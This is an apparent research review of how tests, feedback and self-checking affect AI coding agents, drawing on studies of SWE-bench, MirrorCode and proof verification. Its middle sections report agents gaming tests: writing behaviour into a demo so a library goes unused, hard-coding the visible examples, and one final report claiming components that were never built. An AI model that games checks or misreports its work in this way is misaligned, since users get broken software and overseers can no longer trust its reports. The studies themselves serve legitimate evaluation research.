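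Chen and colleagues compared their agents with ideas from a group of researchers, while InnovationEval compared its agents with a technique that had already proved successful. Even so, agents in both studies had a number to improve, and their results were very different. InnovationEval required a new idea, which the agents couldn't get from measuring the outcome.

### A search for the effect in METR's data

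One 2026 analysis looked for a link between checkability and success in METR's tasks. The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and rate the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes or no. Several concerned feedback, such as whether the agent could easily check its exact score, whether it could build a good substitute for that score and whether error messages showed what had gone wrong. Others covered novelty, similarity to training tasks and how easily the work could be split into smaller parts.

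The analyst then calculated how much better or worse agents did on each task than its length would predict:

*r* = *s* − *p*

Here *s* is the agent's actual success rate on the task and *p* is the rate its time-horizon curve predicts. If the curve predicts 50% and the agent succeeds in five runs out of six, *r* is about 0.33. The analyst averaged *r* over four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and compared the average with the ratings.

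Only one factor had a statistically significant link with success in the expected direction, which was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That link was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures. The three factors the analyst had named as most promising before running the full analysis had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to what was expected.

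This is a problem for Greenblatt's explanation even though a program grades every METR task, which prevents the analysis from comparing tasks that have a verifier with tasks that lack one. The tasks do differ in whether the agent can see its own score, and Greenblatt suspects that performance drops most when it can't. A 20-fold difference in time horizon would also be hard to miss on a task near the limit of an agent's ability. On METR's curve with β equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, an agent with a 50% chance of success on such a task would have a 99% chance if its horizon were 20 times longer.

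Other features of the data could still hide a large effect. Many of METR's tasks are far shorter than the time horizons of the models tested, so agents usually succeed on them with or without good feedback. METR gives a score of zero when an agent cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The ratings came from a model that had no access to reference solutions, and the analyst checked only a few of the ratings. Human completion times are imprecise, which adds error to the predicted success rates. The statistical uncertainty was also large, so the result is weak evidence either way. The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the main causes are similarity to training tasks and the chance to improve a solution in small steps.

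### Novelty, training and small steps

Greenblatt's own trials suggest that novelty matters a lot, even when work is easy to check. Besides the two large software projects, he gave his agents an AI research task that was also easy to check but involved improving something experts had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress, less than a tenth of what they had achieved on the software projects. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. These are one person's estimates from a few projects, but the difference between the two kinds of task is large.

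Similarity to training data is harder to separate from checkability. METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's own tasks: MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar work. Both could be true, because companies prefer to train on tasks that a program can grade. Checkability might then help mainly by letting companies train agents on similar tasks beforehand. In that case, an agent trained on many similar programs could do well on a new one even without tests.

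The models may also have seen the original source code of MirrorCode's programs during training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed to rebuild others that had them. So memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out some effect. The screen doesn't address the broader advantage of training on similar programs.

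Another possible cause is how easily an agent can divide the work. An agent building a toolkit with 40 commands can finish and test one before starting the next. Greenblatt notes that a lot of software consists of many different jobs like this, while systems spread over many computers are much harder to build a little at a time. In an open-ended research project, a poor choice of question can make all the later work useless, even if the agent gets good feedback on each step and does it well.

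### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To measure how much feedback helps, researchers would need to give the same model the same tasks and vary only the feedback it gets while working. On MirrorCode, for example, one group of agents could use the scoring tool and run the original program, while a second group would get the same documentation and example tests but neither of these. Both groups would have the same time and token budgets and be graded on the same hidden tests. The documentation would have to specify the program's behaviour completely, because otherwise the second group would also have less information about the task. Some experiments on coding agents already vary access to tests in this way.

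To study novelty, researchers could repeat the comparison on tasks that need new ideas and tasks that don't. If feedback helped greatly on familiar work but little on new work, Greenblatt's 20-fold ratio would reflect the combination of feedback and familiarity. To study training, they would need a separate experiment with two copies of a model, only one of which had practised on similar tasks.

Removing the tests from a software task wouldn't make it hard to check, because the program would still have a precise specification and a correct output for every input, even if the agent couldn't see them. A strategy memo or a research plan has neither. To measure how feedback affects that kind of work, researchers could have experts comment on only some agents' drafts, then have a separate panel grade all the final versions without knowing which agents had received comments.

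## What do coding agents lose when they cannot run tests?

On small bug fixes, coding agents lose little when they can't run code, but much more when they can't see the tests that will grade their work. Experiments on "access to tests" can seem to contradict each other because the phrase can mean either running code or seeing those tests.

Access to testing can mean running code to try out the program and read the errors. It can also mean running tests the agent wrote itself (self-tests) or getting results from the grader's tests (oracle feedback). Some experiments also let the agent read the code of the grader's tests, which then serves as extra instructions.

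### Repairing bugs without running code

Agents normally run tests often. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench and counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task. To find out what those runs contribute, they had three agents try the same 200 SWE-bench tasks in five modes, for a total of 3,000 repair attempts.

Two of the agents were commercial products, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2. The third was OpenCode running the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Half of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the full benchmark.

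In the strictest mode, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers didn't install the other software the project needs. Two other modes allowed one test run and three test runs, respectively. A fourth allowed any number but asked the agent to consider the cost of each, and the last set no limit. In every mode, the agent could read the project's files.

The table gives the resolve rate in three of the modes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks where the agent's patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

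| Agent | Tasks | Execution banned | One test run | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% |

For the commercial agents, the ban lowered the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Of 400 pairs of attempts with and without the ban, 21 succeeded only without it and 16 only with it. A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from a 2-point gain under the ban to a 4-point loss, so the ban may still have lowered the resolve rate modestly.

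Claude Code didn't always obey the ban on running tests. It started about 0.8 test runs per task, and about half of them gave a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the 100 Verified tasks with the test commands blocked in the agent's settings. Claude Code resolved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run anything. The ban also cut its running time roughly in half.

OpenCode did best with a single test run. With no limit on test runs, test output filled its model's 65,000-token context window, and OpenCode produced a patch for only about half of the tasks.

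### Why the ban made so little difference

Many of the bugs didn't require trial and error. The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of attempts, depending on the agent and whether it could run code. They could also find the fault by reading. On tasks that a commercial agent solved both with and without running code, it edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in either case.

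Running code also failed to expose most of the wrong patches. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. Claude Code ran checks after editing on 80 of these tasks, and the checks passed at least once on 65 (81%). Codex ran checks on 52, and they passed at least once on every one. A few of these patches may have been correct, since OpenAI's audit found hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject working solutions. But in most cases the agent probably checked something different from what the hidden tests check.

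The data don't show that execution matters more for larger repairs. On the 62 Verified tasks where the official fix changes the code in only one place, Claude Code resolved 73% under the ban and 79% with no limit. On the 13 tasks where the fix changes at least four places, it resolved six under the ban and three with no limit. That reversal could easily be chance with so few tasks, and Codex resolved the same number in both modes.

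Some of the benefit that people credit to running code can come from careful reasoning. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a system that makes a model reason explicitly about how code will behave at each stage of a repair. The full system resolved 68% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Without the reasoning steps, it resolved 53%, even though it could still write and run tests. The step that helped most came just before testing, when the model worked out which inputs to try and what the correct outputs would be. Adding it raised the rate from 61% to 68%.

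Memorisation is another possible explanation. The repairs in SWE-bench are public, so a model that saw them in training might not need to run any code. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing the patches each agent wrote with and without execution, which should usually match if the agent is reproducing a memorised repair. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to be the main explanation. Partial memory remains possible, because a model could remember which line was wrong and still write the repair differently each time.

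The researchers also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, and that the ban made almost no difference to it either. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Verified reuses tasks from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and the developers had published their repairs for those tasks even earlier. OpenCode also solves only about 10% of tasks, so a ban could not lower its score by much.

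### How much a passed self-test proves

Claude Code's results can be used to estimate how much an agent learns when its own checks pass. Suppose that 64% of its patches are correct, and that every correct patch and 81% of the wrong ones pass its checks. The chance that a patch is correct, given that it passed, is then:

*P*(correct | pass) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.81) ≈ 0.69

Out of 100 patches, 64 are correct and 36 are wrong. All 64 correct patches pass the agent's checks, but so do about 29 of the wrong ones. A pass should therefore raise the agent's confidence that a patch is correct only from 64% to about 69% (64 of 93).

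A failed check would be much more informative, because under these assumptions it always means that the patch is wrong. But only about 7 patches in 100 would fail. Even if the agent repaired all of them, its success rate would rise only from 64% to 71%. For a pass to justify 95% confidence that a patch is correct, the checks could let through no more than about 9% of the wrong patches.

The 81% may be too high for finished patches, since it counts any task on which the checks passed at least once, perhaps on an earlier version. But assuming that every correct patch passes is generous. If only 90% did, a pass would raise the agent's confidence to just 66%. With Codex's figure of 100% for wrong patches, a pass would give the agent no useful information. Poor self-tests can also do harm. In *ExecCritic* (2026), Tao, Peng and colleagues found that a weak model's tests lowered a repair agent's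 resolve rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, while a stronger model's tests raised it to 65.3%.

### Seeing the grader's tests

Agents gain much more from the tests used to grade them. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) had agents build whole Python libraries from scratch. In each of the 104 tasks, the agent gets an empty folder and a requirements document that describes an existing library. These documents average 18,800 tokens. The grader then runs the existing library's test suite on the agent's version.

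Those tests are normally hidden. In one experiment, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see all of them. The average share of tests passed rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18.

The agent could run code and write its own tests in both conditions, so the gain came from seeing the grader's tests. Besides giving feedback, these tests showed the exact function names and behaviour that the grader checked for. Human annotators had tried to put all of this into the requirements documents, but Ding and colleagues still found that mismatches with the tests were a common cause of failure. The 19-point gain therefore combines the effects of better feedback and clearer instructions.

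Task size partly explains the contrast with the ban on execution. A typical SWE-bench repair changes a few lines of a program that already works, and the surrounding code shows how the new lines should fit. A new library may contain dozens of functions that must all match the tests, and an early mistake can carry over into later work.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest libraries in NL2Repo-Bench gained the least. Showing the tests added 21 percentage points for libraries of up to 1,500 lines, 23 points for those of 1,500 to 4,000 lines, and 10.5 points for larger ones.

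Which tests the agent sees seems to matter more than whether it can run code. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to repair code on SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the tasks in the experiment that banned execution. It solved 94.3% of the tasks when it had the grader's tests, which are normally hidden, but only 68.0% when it had substitutes written by Claude Sonnet 4. On repairs of this size, the ban on running code lowered Claude Code's score by 3 or 4 points, whereas having the grader's tests instead of substitutes raised TDFlow's by 26.

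A system that sees the tests could also write code that passes them without fixing the bug. Three engineers read all 800 of the system's runs with human-written tests, across Verified and Lite, and found only seven cases of this, which they counted as failures.

Having the right tests isn't enough. Han and colleagues gave the hidden tests for SWE-bench Lite to TDFlow and four other systems, all using the older model GPT-4.1. TDFlow solved 88.8% of the tasks, while the others solved 48% to 61%. TDFlow investigates each failing test separately and writes a report on the cause before it attempts another repair.

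These results fit Greenblatt's suspicion that performance drops most when only the grader can check the work. An agent that misunderstands the task would build the same mistake into its own tests, but the grader's tests can help it correct the mistake.

### High scores from an unused library

Oracle feedback can also lead an agent to neglect whatever the tests don't cover. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft with a single task. Agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, for a different web framework. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts that developers could put into their own applications. The agents could read the original source code, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave.

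The grader had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, such as whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows. The library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that should have used the library for this behaviour.

Ma and colleagues ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, nine times with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them without limit and see each test's name and result, but not its code. In six of those 12 runs, the prompt also warned the agent to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

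When the agents had no access to the tests, their work passed between 148 and 189 of the 222. When they had access, it passed 221 or 222 in 11 of the 12 runs. In the other run, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161.

The agents without access to the tests did check their work, but only with short tests of individual functions, which didn't cover clicking, dragging or using the keyboard. One considered testing the table in a browser but decided that its existing tests were enough. Agents with access also worked for longer. The Claude runs took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, so some of the improvement may have come from extra effort.

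The scores for agents without access are slightly uncertain because those agents delivered no demo, so the researchers had to build one for each library. They estimate that these demos could have caused up to eight behaviours per run to be misjudged, which is few compared with the 33 to 74 that the libraries got wrong.

The near-perfect scores did not reflect a serious fault in the libraries. The researchers examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one part was missing from the library or present but unused, because the agent had written the same behaviour directly into the demo. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, although its final report described standalone table components.

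To confirm that parts of the library were unused, the researchers ran an ablation, replacing the library function being checked with one that does nothing and rerunning the relevant tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the demo couldn't have been relying on the library's resizing code. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change cut passes from 29 to 17.

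Disabling the 12 parts that the researchers had classed as unused changed no scores. Disabling three parts they had classed as in use lowered the score each time. An unused part might still work if a developer installed it, but the 222 tests provide no evidence either way.

The instructions required the demo to call the library, but no test enforced this, though it would have been easy to check. The researchers' audit was a short program that looked for such calls, and a grader could have made them a condition of passing.

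The study is too small to show how common the problem is. It covers one task, one agent product and two models, with three runs of each combination. The fault appeared in five of the six GPT-5.5 runs with access to the tests and two of the six Claude runs, both without the warning in the prompt. Even if the 12 runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 28% to 85%.

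### Fitting the visible examples

Agents that can see only a few of the relevant cases may build something that works only on those. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other AI agents. In 20 of these, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. It could submit drafts and receive a score and comments on how they handled the examples. A model judge then graded the finished work from 0 to 100 on six cases the coding agent had not seen.

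Ten of the tasks required building an agent from scratch, and five models attempted each one. In 11 of these 50 runs, the last draft scored at least 90 on the visible examples, but the finished work from those runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

In one task, the model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases. It wrote a script that searched each question for phrases from the two examples and ran queries prepared for those examples. The script scored 96 on the examples but failed all six hidden cases. In five, it stopped because it didn't recognise the type of question, and in the other it looked for a table that didn't exist.

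Hard-coding of this kind explains only part of the gap. The researchers designed the hidden cases to cover requirements that the examples leave out, so an agent that had honestly built only half of what the user asked for would also do worse on them. Of the new agents' runs on hidden cases, 270 left a detailed record, and 157 of those produced nothing the judge could grade, usually because the program stopped with an error.

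Five other tasks, in which coding agents had to improve an existing agent, allow a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The coding agents raised the existing agent's score by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 points on the hidden ones. Some of this difference is also due to selection, because the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases. With only 10 to 50 of those cases, that version may have come out on top partly by chance.

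Two visible examples were still much better than none. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three runs for each number. For an agent that translates scientific PDFs, the average score on hidden cases was 0 without examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For an agent that turns documents into slides, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Scores varied so much between runs that the drop with four examples may not be meaningful.

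The researchers also told the coding agent to invent more cases and test its work on them. The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on the PDF task, a gain within the normal variation between runs, and from 29.6 to 31.2 on the slides.

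## Can agents make up for missing tests by writing their own?

When the grader's tests are hidden, agents can make up for part of the loss by writing their own. On small bug fixes, a strong model's tests gave about half the benefit of the grader's tests, while a weak model's tests made its repairs worse. On tasks with more behaviour to cover, even the strong model's tests hardly helped.

Tao and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty with a function that fails only when given an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may write a patch that handles ordinary lists and a test that tries only ordinary lists. The test passes, and the agent submits the patch with the original bug still in place. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it can overlook the empty list every time.

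A similar mistake came up in their experiments with Django, a framework for building websites. The code was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type, but an agent's first patch checked the type only if the argument counted as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so it skipped the check. The agent found the mistake because the patch failed a test that a separate agent had written.

### How faulty code affects the tests

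A model writes worse tests when it has just written faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) had five models solve short programming problems and kept only the faulty solutions. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation where it had written the code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

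Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the task descriptions alone and 7,789 when it had the code and instructions to check its own tests, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Tests written with the code in view often reached the faulty behaviour more frequently than the others, which suggests that many of them ran the right case but expected the wrong result.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same problem with real bugs in Java projects. When models saw the buggy version of a function instead of the corrected one, the share of their tests that required the faulty behaviour rose from 0.46% to 3.84%, and the share that exposed the bug fell from 8.51% to 2.98%. The stronger models, which wrote the most bug-exposing tests from correct code, also tended to write the most tests requiring the faulty behaviour from buggy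 code.

The share of bug-exposing tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50% when the model first described what the function should do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. The share rose only to 3.17% when the model had both the description and the code.

### How agents test when the choice is theirs

Agents differ widely in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of them, six models each attempted all 500 tasks using simple agent software. Its prompt suggested testing edge cases but left other decisions about testing to the model. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest resolve rate, 74.4%,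 and created test files on 83.6% of tasks.

This comparison doesn't show that testing is useless, because the models also differ in their ability to repair code. The researchers counted only new test files, so GPT-5.2 could still have run the project's existing tests or tried out code with short commands.

Many of the files were closer to experiments than to tests. Those from the other five models contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. A printed value can help the agent understand the program, but the agent must then decide whether the value is right. When the agent writes an assertion, it decides in advance what is right, and more than half of each model's assertions required one exact value. If the agent has misunderstood the task, such an assertion may fail on correct code.

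In the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to tell two models to write new test files and two others not to. The table shows how often each model started or stopped writing test files as told, and how many of the 500 tasks it solved.

| Model | Instruction | Changed as told | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
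| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved tasks was statistically significant. Kimi's result is consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its tests may have helped, though they used a lot of its budget. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks with each prompt, but it solved 27 only with the new prompt and 27 only with the old one. Each model attempted each task once per prompt, so chance may explain much of this difference. Some of the original runs also used an older version of the agent software.

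The small differences fit the findings that Claude Code and Codex did only slightly worse on such repairs when they couldn't run code, and that their own checks usually passed even when the patch was wrong.

### A test that the repair agent can't edit

Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic, a system that assigns testing and repair to separate agents. The test agent receives the bug report and the original code, but never a patch. It writes a test in the project's format, the exact command to run it, and a short description of the behaviour the test checks.

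The system runs this test on the original code, where it must fail because of the bug. A failure caused by a missing package doesn't count. If the test agent doesn't produce a suitable test in five tries, the repair agent's first patch goes straight to grading.

Once a test qualifies, the system freezes it so that the repair agent can't weaken it to make a bad patch pass. The repair agent writes a patch, the system runs the test on it, and the agent sees the output but not the test's code. It can revise the patch up to five times and stops as soon as one passes. It may also submit a failing patch if it believes the test is wrong. The benchmark's hidden tests then determine whether the submitted patch solves the task.

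Failing on the original code is a weak requirement, since a test that expects the wrong behaviour will usually fail there too. Researchers who have the developers' repair can apply a stricter criterion:

*Q* = *B* × *G*

Here *B* is 1 if the test fails on the buggy code and 0 otherwise, and *G* is 1 if it passes on the reference fix and 0 otherwise. *Q* is therefore 1 only if the test does both. An agent working on an unsolved bug has no reference fix, so it can check only *B*. Tao and colleagues used *G* to train and evaluate the test agent, but never to choose tests for the repair agent.

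A test that meets the full criterion can still pass with a bad patch. In the invoicing example, the January test meets the criterion, but it also passes with a patch that bills the customer again in February.

### How much the separate tests helped

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that met the full criterion on 87.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 22.2% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B. The table shows resolve rates without a separate test, with tests by GPT-5.6 Sol, and with oracle feedback from the grader's tests.

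| Repair agent | Benchmark | No separate test | GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.2 points from its own tests and 8.2 from oracle feedback. On SWE-bench Pro, it gained only 0.7 points from its own tests but 11.8 from oracle feedback. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because Pro tasks involve more behaviours. The original code fails an average of 14.4 of the grader's tests per task on Pro and 3.0 on Verified, while the test agent concentrates on one behaviour from the bug report. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

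Qwen's own tests lowered its resolve rate to 57.3%. Apart from variation between runs, the loss must come from tests that rejected correct first patches and led the repair agent to change them. Tests that were too easy to pass can't have caused it, because when a wrong first patch passes, the system submits it, just as it would have without a test.

Training made Qwen's tests useful. One copy of the model learned to write tests from 5,000 examples by a stronger model, and was then rewarded for tests that met the full criterion and distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of its tests that met the criterion rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. A second copy was trained to repair code and to revise its patches after a failed test. Together, the two copies solved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 percentage points more than the untrained repair agent without a separate test. Better first patches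 account for 7.1 of those points, and the tests and revisions for the other 4.3.

The trained pair also used more computation. The test agent could take up to 60 steps per task, and the repair agent took an average of 13 extra steps in the 120 runs where it revised its patch. Tao and colleagues didn't compare systems with equal computation, so giving a single agent more time might also have produced some of the 4.3 points.

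A system may tolerate bad tests better if no single test decides the outcome. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a detailed specification of each bug, a patch based on it and ten test scripts. If the patch fails any script, the system revises the specification and tries again. It then uses the specification whose patch passed the largest share of the scripts. When the researchers simply asked models for tests, only about 13% were correct, judged against the reference fix. After four rounds of revision, 30% to 56% were correct, depending on the model and benchmark.

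Even these unreliable tests were better than none. When the researchers replaced them with a model's direct judgment of the specification, the resolve rate fell by 7.7 points on average. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system cost $1.47 per solved task, compared with $1.05 for the strongest competing agent.

### Tests written from requirements

A bug report describes something that has gone wrong, but for a new feature, an agent may have only a description of what the software should do. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,051 such requirements from eight open-source projects. The researchers removed the code for the required behaviour, so the agents couldn't copy its mistakes or run their tests on it.

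A test that passes on the finished software may check almost nothing, so the researchers also measured which faults each test could detect. They made many copies of the software, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted function call. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the correct software but fails on the mutant. A test is "kill-complete" if it kills every mutant that the developers' own test for the same requirement kills.

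Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the most passing tests of any agent. Its tests passed for 82.8% of requirements but were kill-complete for only 33.8%, meaning they killed every mutant that the developers' tests killed. This standard is strict, since missing one mutant out of a hundred counts as failure, and the agent's passing tests killed an average of 91% of those mutants. But even with the threshold lowered to 95%, the agent succeeded on only 53.9% of requirements.

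Kill-completeness measures how closely a test matches the developers' test in detecting artificial faults. It doesn't count the detection of faults that the developers missed, and a test that falls short may still be a reasonable interpretation of the requirement. But weak checks were a common reason for falling short. Of this agent's passing tests that weren't kill-complete, 77.9% ran the faulty code for at least one artificial fault they should have detected and still passed.

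Most of the shortfalls involved something the requirement didn't state. For one software kit, the requirements named a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Only 9 of 320 passing tests for these requirements were kill-complete. When one of the researchers reworded 17 of the requirements to mention the whole response, Codex with GPT-6 Luna went from 2 kill-complete tests to 14. The added information helped, but the researcher knew what the developers' tests checked, so the result doesn't show that an agent could supply that information itself.

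The agents could have found that information themselves in 120 of the 200 tests the researchers examined closely, because it was in files the agents could read. Using a more expensive model helped little. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but was kill-complete on only 3 percentage points more of the requirements.

### Why separate agents can make the same mistake

Self-tests are most useful when they fail on the patches that are wrong. The chance that a faulty patch gets through is:

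*P*(wrong patch passes) = *P*(patch is wrong) × *P*(test misses the fault | patch is wrong)

Having a separate agent write the tests is meant to reduce the share of wrong solutions that pass them. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, that share was about 86% when the model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code and 75% when it started a new one. At those rates, if 30 out of 100 solutions were wrong, about 26 would pass in the same conversation and 22 or 23 in a new one. The rates are probably lower for typical faults, because the researchers kept the hardest fault to detect from each task. The 75% also includes faults that were missed because the tests were weak, so it doesn't show how often the model repeated its own misunderstanding.

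The ExecCritic results suggest that the quality of the tests matters more than whether the tester and the repair agent are different models. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests raised its own resolve rate by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 4.1, and both repair agents gained 8.2 points from oracle feedback. If GPT-5.6 Sol often missed the same problems when writing tests as when repairing code, its tests should have helped Qwen more than they helped GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only indirect evidence, because the two repair agents differ in how well they use feedback.

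Tao and colleagues warn that separate agents can still share a mistaken reading of the bug report. A fresh start protects the test agent from mistakes in the repair agent's code and reasoning, but not from mistakes in the report, which both agents read, or from habits that both models learned in training. If the invoicing report doesn't mention time zones, two agents may both assume that every customer's month ends when the company's does. Asking the person who wrote the report would then be more useful than writing another test.

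## Can models judge work when there is no answer key?

Most work outside programming has no tests to run, so the agent or another model has to read the result and decide whether it is good. Language models can now find many of the mistakes in a mathematical proof or code without an answer key, especially if they have been trained to do so. But they do little better than guessing at predicting which of two research proposals experts will prefer.

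### Why checking can be easier than producing

Suppose someone has to colour a map of 50 countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to colour the map, and a bad early choice may not cause trouble until near the end. Even a person who could never solve the puzzle can check a finished map in minutes, because 50 countries on a flat map can form at most 144 pairs of neighbours.

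Checking a research plan may be hardly any easier than writing it. A reader can quickly check the budget and references, but judging whether the experiment would answer the question takes much of the knowledge needed to design it. Whether the question deserves a year of work also depends on results that nobody has yet.

When a model reviews its own answer, it gets no new information from outside. It can only add more reasoning, which helps if the review catches errors that the model missed while writing and leaves correct work alone. The change in the share of correct answers is:

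Δ = (1 − *q*) × *r* − *q* × *d*

Here *q* is the share of answers that are correct before the review, *r* is the chance that the review turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *d* is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If *q* is 75%, the review helps only if *r* is more than three times *d*. If *q* is 95%, *r* must be more than 19 times *d*. A model that is usually right therefore has to review its work very accurately to improve its answers.

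A model can also use its judgment to choose between several drafts. This requires it to rank good drafts above bad ones more often than chance would, but not to repair the bad ones.

### Early experiments on self-correction

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had models write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. This raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, including dialogue and code optimisation, but made almost no difference on mathematics problems.

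Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier gains on reasoning problems had depended on knowing the right answer. Those earlier experiments stopped the model as soon as its answer was correct, which sets *d* to zero in the formula above.

When an answer key showed GPT-3.5 which of its answers were wrong, its score on a common-sense test with five options per question rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Replacing each wrong answer with a random choice from the remaining options, and stopping once the answer was right, would have done nearly as well, reaching 87.9% after two guesses. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to change its answers, its score fell to 38.1% after one round of review.

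Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found a similar problem in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. One of their tasks was graph colouring, the general form of the map puzzle. Answers to these problems are easy to check, but GPT-4 checked them badly. It solved 16% of the problems in one attempt and only 2% when it criticised and revised its own answers. When a program did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved more than twice as many as in one attempt. Most of the benefit remained even when the program's feedback was only to try again, with no explanation of the mistake.

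These results come from 2023 models. By 2026, self-criticism had become useful on many problems with definite answers. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, it raised average scores on coding, mathematics and knowledge questions without any outside judgment of the models' answers.

### Training a model to check proofs

A written proof is harder to check than a coloured map but easier than a research plan. Software can't check it until someone translates it into a formal language, but mathematicians can grade it by agreed standards. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to grade proofs this way. Without such training, their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

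The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, and 0 for a fundamental flaw. The team then trained a verifier model by rewarding it for giving scores close to the mathematicians'.

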